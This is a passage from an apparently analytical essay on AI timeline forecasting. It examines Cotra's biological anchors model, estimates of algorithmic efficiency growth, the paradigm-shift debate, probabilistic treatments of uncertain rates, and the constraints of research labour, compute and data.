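| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 20% | 2 years | 4 OOM |
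| Evolution: all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOM |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures are far too low. Cotra set the lifetime figure well above the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs, partly on the grounds that human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The three neural-network anchors assume a model with about as much processing power as a brain. They differ in their horizon, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The short horizon runs from a second to about 17 minutes, the medium one up to 12 days and the long one up to 32 years.

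It makes sense that the rates vary with how much compute a transformative model needs. If it needs only 10^28 FLOP, today's methods are already close to the best possible and further savings should be few and hard to find, whereas if it needs 10^41, there must be a lot of waste to remove. Hadshar (2023) quotes Cotra making this argument in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

All of these halving times are longer than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image recognition, which was Cotra's main source. Cotra deliberately chose a slower rate because image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers couldn't work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one, and any savings would have to carry over from other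 tasks. Cotra also thought that a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, before its total training compute could halve.

These arguments are reasonable, but there was also evidence for a faster rate. AlexNet's accuracy was an old target by 2019, and few developers were still trying to reach it with less compute. The same study had found that the compute needed for machine translation, a task closer to what today's models do, halved about every six months. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of the model's four main components.

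### Does the rate matter?

One possible defence of the model is that an error in this input has little effect on its forecast, and Hadshar's results seem to support this. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar put predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament into a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet. The superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, expected the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition result to halve every 1.6 years. Hadshar lengthened this to 2.72 years to imitate Cotra's adjustment for narrow benchmarks, and the model's output barely changed. The other inputs mattered far more. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, where Cotra had assumed 2.5, and they expected chip prices to fall more slowly too. With their inputs, the model's median date moved from 2050 to about 2090.

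With the superforecasters' inputs, physical compute grows by only 0.11 OOM a year, while algorithmic progress with a halving time of 1.6 years adds 0.19, so compute growth can't explain the result by outweighing algorithmic progress. The ceilings are a more likely explanation, assuming that Hadshar's copy kept them, because a faster rate would then only make progress stop sooner.

The table shows how strong this effect is for a gap of 12 OOM, roughly the distance in 2020 between the largest training run and the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra assumed that after 2025 the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and spending would double every 2 years, so physical compute would grow by 0.27 OOM a year. The table also uses the faster growth of 0.6 OOM a year from the earlier examples. The last two columns give the years needed to close the gap.

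| Growth in physical compute | Ceiling on algorithmic gains | 30-month halving | 8-month halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 OOM a year | None | 30.7 | 16.6 |
| 0.27 OOM a year | 3 OOM | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| 0.6 OOM a year | None | 16.7 | 11.4 |
| 0.6 OOM a year | 3 OOM | 16.7 | 15.0 |

With slow compute growth and Cotra's ceiling of 3 OOM on algorithmic progress, the forecast is the same whether the halving time is 30 months or 8. Algorithms contribute 3 OOM in either case, and the date then depends on compute growth. Without the ceiling, the two halving times give forecasts 14 years apart. So the defence is correct about Cotra's model, but only because of the ceiling, which had even less data behind it than the rate.

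An error in the rate of algorithmic progress also matters less when the range of possible compute requirements is wide. Cotra's distribution covered about 20 OOM. If the probability were spread evenly over that range, each OOM would hold 5%, and an extra 2 OOM of algorithmic progress by some date would raise the chance of transformative AI by about 10 percentage points. If a forecaster has narrowed the range to 4 OOM, the same progress can raise the chance by 50 points. Forecasters narrow the range as they learn more, so an error that was harmless in 2020 becomes more serious with each update. For instance, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, now rules out a horizon of seconds because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative.

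### Paradigm shifts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, raised a more basic objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Through an imagined dialogue, he argued that big advances in AI replace the existing method rather than continue a smooth curve, and that the new method uses computation so differently that the old estimates no longer apply. The first successful design might not have the properties that Cotra's parameters describe. If human-level AI arrived in 2040, he expected it to come "via some route that you don't know how to take".

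Yudkowsky tested the steady rate by applying it to the past and found two of its implications implausible. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, a program built with 2006 techniques should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which did so a decade later. A language model built with techniques from before the transformer should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute.

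The Go example is convincing, although it's a thought experiment that nobody has run. There is now some data for the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 7 to 10, or about three halvings. At a halving every 30 months, that one design would account for seven or eight years of progress.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had never assumed today's methods would be the ones to succeed. Her model estimates when somebody could afford one brute-force route. Somebody may well have taken that route or found a cheaper one by then, so the estimated date is a "soft upper bound". A new paradigm would make the actual date earlier, and the bound would still hold. Karnofsky also doubted that anyone should confidently expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040. Deep learning (training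 neural networks with many layers) had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and methods had probably changed more often before 2012 because there had been so little progress.

Karnofsky's argument supports treating the date as a bound, but it makes the steady rate a poor best guess. If the rate covers only incremental progress, and shifts can only add to it, then a forecaster who wants a median should choose a faster rate. Cotra still used the result as a rough central estimate, on the grounds that other omissions had the opposite effect. In the short term, robustness testing, regulation or missing datasets could delay transformative AI even after the compute became affordable.

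How much shifts matter depends on their size and frequency. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates the frequency with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for an event is about as long as the time since the last one. Nine years after the transformer, the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within three. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within five. These are rough guesses, because the rule uses no information about AI except the time since the last advance.

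If a tenfold improvement arrives about once a decade on average, the next ten years have a 37% chance of containing none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. These improvements are too rare to average out as small innovations do. Still, a tenfold gain is only one OOM. It would bring the date forward by about two and a half years at the slow combined rate in the first row of the table, and by one year at the fastest. Shifts of this size make the trend less regular, but it remains useful. Yudkowsky's objection would defeat the case for using the trend only if a future shift is worth many OOM at once, or changes what compute can do so much that no multiplier describes it.

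### The record since 2020

Alexander had reviewed the draft and the dispute around it in *Biological Anchors* (2022), and returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then most people in the debate expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, which made Cotra's median of about 2050 look some twenty years too late. That judgment relied on other forecasts, because transformative AI had not arrived. People could not yet check the date itself, but they could check the forecast's inputs.

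For these figures, Alexander relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's data with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, the author of a 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Both had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but they assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, which halves the compute needed for a given result about every 30 months. Epoch AI's figure was 200% a year, or a factor of 3. Effective compute was predicted to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew 10.7-fold.

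The forecast was too low by 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, and the algorithmic rate accounts for 0.36 of that, a little over three quarters. Alexander concludes that correcting this one number would have brought the forecast very close to current views. When Crox put all of Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 instead of the original 2043. That model also lets AI speed up AI research, so the 2030 date doesn't show what a single steady rate would have predicted.

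In the simple case, the error seems harder to divide between algorithms and compute. Without a ceiling, the slow rates for both inputs close the gap in 30.7 years and the fast rates close it in 11.4, a difference of about 19 years. Correcting the algorithmic rate first removes 14 of those years and leaves 5 for compute, while correcting compute first leaves only 5 for algorithms. The order is arbitrary, so the algorithmic rate accounts for anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the error. Alexander's figures attribute more of the error to algorithms because they cover the early years, when the compute forecast was good. Cotra expected compute growth to slow after 2025.

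Cotra's downward adjustment caused only part of the algorithmic error. With the unadjusted 16-month halving time and slow compute growth, the gap closes in 24.2 years. Using the unadjusted image data would have removed about 6.5 of the 14 years of error, and the other 7.6 come from the difference between image recognition and the later language-model figures. Alexander attributes this difference to task difficulty, arguing that researchers had already found the easy savings at AlexNet's level, that plenty remained at the frontier, and that measured rates can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. That may excuse Cotra, but it weakens the case for a steady rate. If the rate depends so much on the task, even a smooth trend on one task is weak evidence about another.

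The ceilings also look too low now. Six years of threefold annual growth add up to 2.9 OOM, which is nearly all of the 3 OOM that Cotra allowed for the medium-horizon anchor up to 2100 and well past the 2 OOM for the short-horizon one. Someone could still defend the ceilings by arguing that savings on language modelling don't carry over fully to a transformative task. But a forecaster who updates the halving time to 8 months and keeps the old ceilings will get almost no change in the date, because of limits that now have little support.

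Alexander thinks the smooth-trend side has mostly been right about paradigm shifts so far. The scaling laws have largely held. The one recent break came in 2024, with the move to models that use more compute while answering, and it was too small to explain a miss of this size. Yudkowsky had suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off at about GPT-4's level. Models have gone far beyond that, but developers also changed how they train them, so the result isn't a clean test of his suspicion. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late.

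A rebuttal on LessWrong in February 2026 disputed this scoring on the grounds that the 2024 change was exactly the kind of event Yudkowsky had described. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, while GPT-5 probably used less than 10 times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. A commenter replied that using extra compute when the model is answering soon costs more than hiring people, so it gives a one-off boost and barely changes the long-run trend. Both may be right. The boost was real, and a model that counts only training compute would miss it, but a one-off boost doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

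The rebuttal's other argument is that multiplying rough guesses fails when one of them has no connection to reality. The method works well when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, and five such guesses typically give an error of less than a factor of five. But the author thought the compute requirement had no connection to reality. For example, nematode worms do over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, and it is hard to see what that has to do with the computation needed to design an AI. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors offset each other, and that the most plausible anchor alone gives nearly the same date.

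Errors in the algorithmic rate compound. Cotra's yearly factor was too low by a factor of 2.3, which would be a modest error in a quantity that enters the calculation once. Over six years it grows to a factor of about 150, and over thirty years to nearly 11 OOM. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had noticed the problem well before the retrospective. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and Alexander quotes his warning that the model was overconfident because it treated algorithmic efficiency and compute prices as single fixed values.

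## The case for a wide distribution over rates

To address the model's overconfidence, Hobbhahn replaced the single halving time with a distribution, a range of possible rates with a probability for each. A computer picks a rate at random from this distribution, calculates the resulting arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs with an arrival date by 2040 is the forecast probability of arrival by that year.

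Hobbhahn didn't build such a model himself. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he put a faster halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years into Cotra's model, still as a fixed value. He also changed several other inputs and got a median date of about 2036. He then widened his personal forecast by judgement, with a 10% chance of arrival by about 2028, a median of about 2041 and a 25% chance of a date after 2058. By December 2023, he had moved the median to 2030 or earlier. Widening a range by judgement is better than ignoring the uncertainty, but it doesn't show how wide the range should be or which side should be longer, some of which can be worked out with arithmetic.

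### From uncertain rates to uncertain dates

The table applies three halving times to the illustrative gap of 6 OOM, first with physical compute growing by 0.6 OOM a year and then with it held constant. The halving times of 2 and 22 months are the ends of Ho and colleagues' wider interval.

| Halving time | OOM per year (a) | Years to close the gap, c = 0.6 | Years to close the gap, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
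| 2 months | 1.81 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 8 months | 0.45 | 5.7 | 13 |
| 22 months | 0.16 | 7.9 | 37 |

With compute growing, the fastest and slowest rates lead to dates 5.4 years apart. Without growth in compute, the dates are 33 years apart.

Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress matters more than uncertainty about the gap when compute grows slowly, for example after developers can no longer keep tripling their spending. Suppose the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 9 OOM. At a halving time of 8 months and with compute growing, that range moves the forecast date by 5.7 years, about as much as the uncertainty in the rate does. With no growth in compute, the range moves the date by 13 years, and the uncertainty in the rate moves it two and a half times as far.

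Symmetric uncertainty about the rate also gives a longer tail of late dates and a later mean date, because T = G / (c + a) changes much more at slow rates than at fast ones. Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.75, which averages 0.45. With compute growing, the gap closes in 8.0 or 4.4 years. The mean is 6.2 years, half a year longer than the 5.7 years at the average rate. Without compute growth, the gap closes in 40 or 8 years, and the mean of 24 years is almost double the 13 years at the average rate.

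The median date, however, stays at 5.7 years if the distribution over rates is continuous, with half its probability on each side of 0.45, because a faster rate always means an earlier date.

The mean wait can be infinite. If compute doesn't grow and every rate between 0 and 0.9 OOM a year is equally likely, the chance of still waiting after t years is 6.7 / t once t exceeds 6.7. The chance of waiting more than 67 years is 10%, and the chance of waiting more than 670 is 1%. This probability falls too slowly for the mean to be finite, although the median is only 13 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for AI systems that speed up their own improvement. If the strength of that feedback is uncertain and might be only just enough for runaway growth, the expected wait is infinite even assuming it is enough. A forecaster with a wide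 distribution should therefore report the median and some percentiles rather than the mean.

### Uncertainty also makes early dates more likely

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett, who later worked at Epoch AI, criticised Cotra's use of single values because it left uncertainty about them out of the final distribution of dates. He also expected slower hardware progress, and concluded that the forecast should be both wider and later. A reader replied that the added uncertainty should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030, because it makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones.

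The published interval of 2 to 22 months is lopsided when converted to OOM a year. Its fast end is 1.35 above the 8-month rate, while its slow end is only 0.29 below. With compute growing at 0.6 OOM a year, the fast end brings the date forward by 3.2 years and the slow end delays it by 2.1. A slowdown delays the date by more than an equal speedup brings it forward, but here the lopsided interval outweighs that effect.

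*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* has an interval of the same shape. It infers algorithmic progress from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It divides the growth rate of task length by how strongly task length responds to training compute, then subtracts the growth in compute. This gives an estimate of 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. The interval is stretched on the fast side because the calculation divides by an uncertain number, much as dividing by an uncertain rate stretches the late side of the dates.

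The tail of late dates returns when a model lets growth in compute slow down. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, gives this as one reason its own distribution is skewed. Another year of data should normally make its forecast more certain, but evidence for later dates could make it less certain, because the uncertainty "gets smeared out over more years in the right tail". In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group moved its dates slightly earlier and became somewhat more confident.

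### Errors that average out and errors that build up

A forecast of algorithmic efficiency can go wrong because researchers mismeasured the past rate, because good and bad years don't quite cancel, or because the future rate differs from the past one. These errors grow at different speeds, and a model that includes only the slowest-growing one will give far too narrow a range.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the first two for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They put themselves at many points in the past, estimated each technology's trend from its five latest yearly changes in cost, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to check. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and the effects of the shocks are permanent. For a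 forecast τ years ahead from m yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ² / m

The τ term comes from the yearly shocks. It is a squared error, so the typical error from shocks grows with the square root of the forecast's length and doubles when the forecast is four times as long. The τ² / m term comes from mismeasuring the trend, and the typical error from that grows in proportion to the forecast's length. With five years of data, the two terms are equal in a five-year forecast, but the trend term is four times as large as the shock term in a 20-year forecast.

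More data reduces measurement error, but not the uncertainty about whether the old rate will continue or whether a rate measured on one task applies to another. The forecast error from that uncertainty grows in proportion to time. If plausible long-run rates typically differ from the central one by 0.2 OOM a year, the forecast is uncertain by 2 OOM after ten years and 4 OOM after twenty, however well past progress has been measured. If the rate drifts, the errors can grow even faster.

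Yearly fluctuation in progress adds much less uncertainty to a forecast than not knowing the long-run rate. With six steady innovations a year, as in the case for a single rate, the yearly gain typically differs from the average by about 0.18 OOM. Over the 5.7 years of the illustrative case, these deviations add up to about 0.43 OOM, which moves the date by only five months. A simulation that includes only this fluctuation would therefore forecast transformative AI in 5.7 years, give or take five months, while the published halving times imply anything from 2.5 to 7.9 years. The simulation understates the uncertainty because all its runs share the same long-run rate, even though each run looks different.

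Yearly fluctuation may be larger than this. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster also fluctuate more. If algorithmic efficiency fits the same relationship and improves by a factor of 2.8 a year, slightly faster than any technology in their data, it would fluctuate by about 0.35 OOM a year. Over ten years, these fluctuations alone would give a typical forecast error of 1.1 OOM. Estimating the trend from nine years of data, about as many as Ho and colleagues had, raises the error to 1.6 OOM. Even this large error assumes that the trend never changes.

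Progress also fluctuates more when it comes in a few big jumps. In the feedback model by Li and colleagues, each new idea multiplies the quality of AI software and makes the next idea arrive sooner. If each idea brings a 10% improvement, their formulas give an average of 17 months to runaway growth, with a standard deviation of about 2 months. If each idea brings a tenfold improvement, the average is 25 months and the standard deviation is 16 months. These figures use the paper's illustrative settings and aren't offered as forecasts.

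A range of yearly factors that looks modest becomes very wide over a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts efficiency gains for language models at 3 times a year and says that existing studies cannot rule out 2 to 6. Over four years, 2 times a year compounds to 16, 3 times to 81 and 6 times to about 1,300. The report says that at the upper bound, models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. This seems too low, because a saving of that size over four years requires only 1.8 to 3.2 times a year, roughly the lower half of the report's range.

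### When compute and algorithms slow down together

A forecaster who gives distributions to both *c* and *a* also has to decide whether they are correlated. Suppose each could be half or one and a half times its value in the illustrative case. Compute would then grow by 0.3 or 0.9 OOM a year, and algorithmic efficiency by 0.225 or 0.675 OOM.

| Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Years to close the gap |
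|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 3.8 |
| Fast | Slow | 5.3 |
| Slow | Fast | 6.2 |
| Slow | Slow | 11.4 |

If compute growth and algorithmic progress are independent, all four rows are equally likely. If they always rise and fall together, only the first and last rows can happen, and the dates are nearly eight years apart. If researchers make up for scarce compute with better algorithms, only the middle rows can happen, and almost no uncertainty remains. The same two distributions can therefore give a very wide or a very narrow forecast.

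Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress and hardware progress rise and fall together. Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (Epoch AI, 2023) points out that better algorithms and more compute contributed about equally to progress in chess programs, optimisation software and programs that solve logical puzzles. This would be an odd coincidence if algorithms came purely from theoretical insight, but it makes more sense if researchers need a lot of compute to test ideas, or if some algorithms only start to work well on faster hardware. Barnett recommended holding this view only tentatively. In the discussion of Cotra's draft, he acknowledged that slower hardware progress would put more pressure on researchers to innovate, but thought they would also have less hardware for testing new ideas.

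### Two forecasts from 2023

Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model in May 2023. It keeps Cotra's three-part structure but replaces most of the fixed values with distributions, and it derives the compute requirement from a scaling law instead of biology. The lower a language model's loss, the more text a judge needs to tell its writing from a human expert's. The argument is that an AI that can write something as long as a scientific paper without the judge noticing must be about as competent as a scientist. The required length is one of the uncertain inputs, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

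This reasoning gives an upper bound on the compute required, because there may be ways to build transformative AI that take less compute than imitating human writing. Epoch AI therefore moved each requirement two sevenths of the way toward 10^25 FLOP on a log scale, so 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30.

For algorithmic efficiency, the model has three uncertain inputs:

- **A baseline rate** of 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, taken from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image recognition.
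- **A transfer multiplier** for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI is than progress in image recognition. Epoch's researchers chose it in an internal poll, and its median is 0.66 in the published specification. Together with the baseline rate, that gives about 0.27 OOM a year, or a halving every 14 months.
- **A ceiling** on the total gain, also from a poll, with a median of about 5 OOM and an 80% interval of roughly 2 to 12.

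Each run draws one value for each input and keeps it until the end of the century. If algorithmic progress starts slow in a run, it stays slow, and efficiency levels off as it approaches the ceiling. The model includes uncertainty about the long-run rate, which builds up fastest, and leaves out yearly fluctuation, which hardly matters by comparison. Its weakness is that it draws the algorithmic rate independently of the growth in spending. If Barnett was right that hardware drives algorithmic progress, the model has too few runs in which algorithmic progress and spending growth are both slow or both fast.

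In the version Epoch last revised in January 2024, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Its 10th percentile was 2025, its median 2029 and its 90th percentile 2084. Uncertainty about the rate is only one cause of the long tail of late dates, since the model also limits spending to a share of the world economy and uses a wide distribution for the requirement.

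Epoch's inputs were also unstable. Epoch began with an interval of 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year from an internal poll, then replaced it in July 2023 with 0.21 to 0.65, based on the image-recognition data. In October it moved to 0.244 to 0.775 and also raised its assumption about investment growth. The median date had been 2036 with the summer defaults. A forecast whose median moves by about seven years within months of publication needs a wide distribution. Epoch warned readers not to take the output as its researchers' overall view, and noted that a model which only extrapolates trends may overstate the chance of very late dates.

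Barnett's own forecast, from the same month as the model's release, was much more cautious. He centred the compute requirement on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOM, and expected transformative AI within 15 years if nothing interfered. After allowing for regulation, other delays and errors in the model, he put the median at 2045. The most likely single year was 2029, sixteen years before the median, because the distribution has a long late tail. He gave an 18% chance by 2030, 47% before 2043 and 78% by 2100. The Direct Approach model, with its later inputs, gave three times his probability for 2030. Much of the gap arises because the model extrapolates trends and leaves out regulation and other disruptions.

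Current models still produce wide ranges. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, presents a model with only eight parameters. In most of the model's simulations, AI efficiency rises by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 million by 2035, a spread of four orders of magnitude.

### What the tournament forecasters expected

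The superforecasters' predictions that Hadshar put into Cotra's model came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra on only one of the three inputs, efficiency. But the forecasts are not closely comparable, because the superforecasters predicted image recognition up to 2030, while Cotra predicted progress towards a transformative model up to 2100.

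Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compared the same forecasts with Epoch's. Next to those, the superforecasters looked slow.

| Forecast | OOM per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, across six anchors | 0.09–0.15 | 24–42 months |
| Superforecasters | 0.09–0.20 | 18–40 months |
| Tournament experts | 0.15–0.23 | 16–24 months |
| Epoch AI, summer 2023 | 0.21–0.65 | 6–17 months |

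Using the superforecasters' figures for efficiency and spending moved the Direct Approach model's median from 2036 to 2065 and lowered its probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 70% to 38%. Spending growth made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. But in Cotra's model, changing the halving time barely affected the result. How much uncertainty about the rate matters therefore depends on the model.

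The superforecasters' range was narrow considering how little they felt they knew. Some teams extrapolated the 44-fold gain from 2012 to 2019 and got nearly 10,000-fold by 2030. Others pointed out that progress was uneven, that OpenAI's public record of efficiency results had hardly changed, and that developers cared more about building large models than efficient ones. One team, which concluded that "no one seems to know," thought stagnation might be as plausible as further exponential growth.

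The range is narrow partly because of how Hadshar converted the forecasts into growth rates. Hadshar calculated the fast end from the growth between the forecasters' high estimates for 2024 and for 2030. If a forecaster thought efficiency might already be very high in 2024, that raises both estimates and cancels out of the growth rate. The fast end of 0.20 OOM a year is even below the 0.23 that Hernandez and Brown had measured, so the true range of opinion was probably wider.

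Later scoring suggests that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the experts gave 24.6%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the typical forecaster did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events, but it supports centring a distribution on the measured trend and being careful about using opinion to shift it.

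### Objections and replies

Barnett warned against relying on the trend itself in a comment on *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, which Erich Grunewald had posted in March 2023. The post took a halving time of 4 to 25 months from image recognition and lengthened it by half for transformers. Barnett replied that researchers really knew the rate only for image recognition, that even this interval was very wide, and that progress might slow once developers ran out of research talent or hardware for experiments. In his experience, fast algorithmic progress often made compute-based forecasts come out early, so extrapolating it naively gave "a false impression of high confidence".

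Part of this warning is out of date. Researchers have since measured progress in language models several times, and their central estimates mostly match or exceed the image-recognition figure. But they have not narrowed the range. For the models with the best training recipes, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives estimates from 3x to 40x a year. Barnett's point about talent and hardware also still holds, because a better measurement of the past rate doesn't explain what produced it.

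David Roodman raised a different problem in his April 2020 review of an early version of Cotra's report. Cotra had averaged six distributions for the compute requirement from frameworks that contradicted one another. Roodman argued that the distributions were all supposed to measure the same thing, and that averaging them threw away information. The standard way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply the probabilities and rescale the products so they add up to one.

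The same choice arises with rates. Suppose one study finds 0.3 OOM a year and another 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging the two distributions and multiplying them both give a central value of 0.6, but the standard deviation is 0.36 after averaging and 0.14 after multiplying. In the illustrative case, one standard deviation either way covers 3.8 to 7.1 years after averaging and 4.5 to 5.7 after multiplying. Multiplying also puts most of the probability around 0.6, which is not very likely under either study's distribution.

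Readers of the review answered that Cotra's anchors were rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system would be like. If one is right, the others are wrong, so multiplying their distributions makes no sense. This seems correct, and it applies to most of the published rates too. Catch-up and frontier rates measure different things, so multiplying their distributions would give a precise estimate that describes neither rate. Even studies of the same quantity often share data and researchers, so they are not independent measurements.

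Roodman's objection still has some force, because he mainly wanted forecasters to ask why the frameworks disagreed and to look for one that reconciled them. An average of every published rate would include catch-up figures that don't belong in a forecast of the first transformative system, so there is good reason to narrow the distribution by removing them. Forecasters should do this kind of work before averaging over the possibilities that remain.

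The more serious complaint is that a wide distribution can hide ignorance about what causes progress. A forecaster who puts *a* between 0.16 and 1.81 may be describing past progress honestly and still have no idea what would happen if governments restricted the supply of chips, or if AI systems took over most of the research.

Farmer and Lafond's results are probably the best reply. The two made useful forecasts for dozens of technologies without knowing why any particular cost rose or fell. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. The reply is limited because none of those technologies carried out its own research, and because the forecasting model assumes that the trend stays constant.

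A distribution can also help a forecaster see which inputs need closer study. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests that if Cotra had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. That depends on how wide the distribution was. Suppose Cotra had centred it on a halving time of 30 months and put 80% of the probability within a factor of two either way, from 15 to 60 months. A halving time of 8 months or less would then have had a probability below 1%. With a factor of four either way, the probability would have been about 11%, which is high enough to prompt a closer look.

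Some decisions can be made without knowing what drives algorithmic progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to accept that experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question, and to favour investments that are valuable across many scenarios. A distribution over dates is enough to choose a safety measure that would be worth having in 2029 or in 2045. To judge a policy that would itself change the rate of progress, such as a limit on computing power, a forecaster must also estimate how much *a* would fall if *c* did. That requires modelling the experiments, people and data that algorithmic progress depends on.

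## The case for several processes that each limit progress

To improve a training method, developers need people with ideas, chips to test the ideas on, data, and time to train the models. A shortage of any one of these can slow progress even when the others are plentiful. A forecaster who accounts for each separately must estimate more than one who extends a trend or assigns probabilities to many rates of progress.

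### Five candidate constraints

Every better method starts as somebody's idea, so the number of researchers is an obvious place to look for a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an equation that is common in the economics of growth:

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. With φ = 0.5, for example, a hundredfold rise in efficiency reduces a fixed-size team's annual percentage gain to a tenth of its original level.

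Research effort therefore has to keep growing to maintain the same rate of progress, and so far it has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. AI systems now do part of the research, but people still limit progress if some steps, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, require them.

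Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, training models that the companies never released, and other research. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of FLOP is probably lower than their share of spending. The figures show that developers think experiments are worth a lot of money, but not that a lack of compute is what holds research back.

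Data grows far more slowly than compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 1.03 times a year for web text and 4 times a year for pretraining compute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that training sets will become about as large as the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Once data stops growing, the data term in the Chinchilla scaling law stays constant no matter how large the model gets. A data shortage can also reduce *a* directly, since better filtering and AI-generated text probably produced much of the measured efficiency gain.

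The time that training runs take can also limit progress. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run with newer chips and methods. The limit on run length mainly restricts physical compute, but training time can also slow algorithmic progress. Suppose a run takes three months and researchers have to see the finished model before they can make the next improvement, so they get four rounds a year. If each round improves efficiency by a factor of 1.5, the yearly gain is a factor of about 5. A yearly gain of 60 would require a factor of about 2.8 from every round. Researchers can develop many improvements in parallel, however, so this limit applies only to those that build on each other.

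The last candidate is the scale at which researchers can test a method. If a small experiment doesn't reveal how a method will perform in a huge training run, they need experiments close to the size of the largest runs. Whitfill and Wu write the number of these near-frontier experiments as

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x describes how far researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. Now suppose research compute triples while the largest run grows fourfold. The developer has three times as much compute for research, but can run a quarter fewer near-frontier experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help with this, because they make the experiment and the full run cheaper by the same proportion. How much this matters depends on whether gains really do change with scale.

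### Products, minimums and the formula between them

Research labour L and compute for experiments K together produce an amount Y of useful research each year. All three start at 1. The forecast depends heavily on the formula that connects them.

The most forgiving choice is a product:

Y = L^w × K^(1−w)

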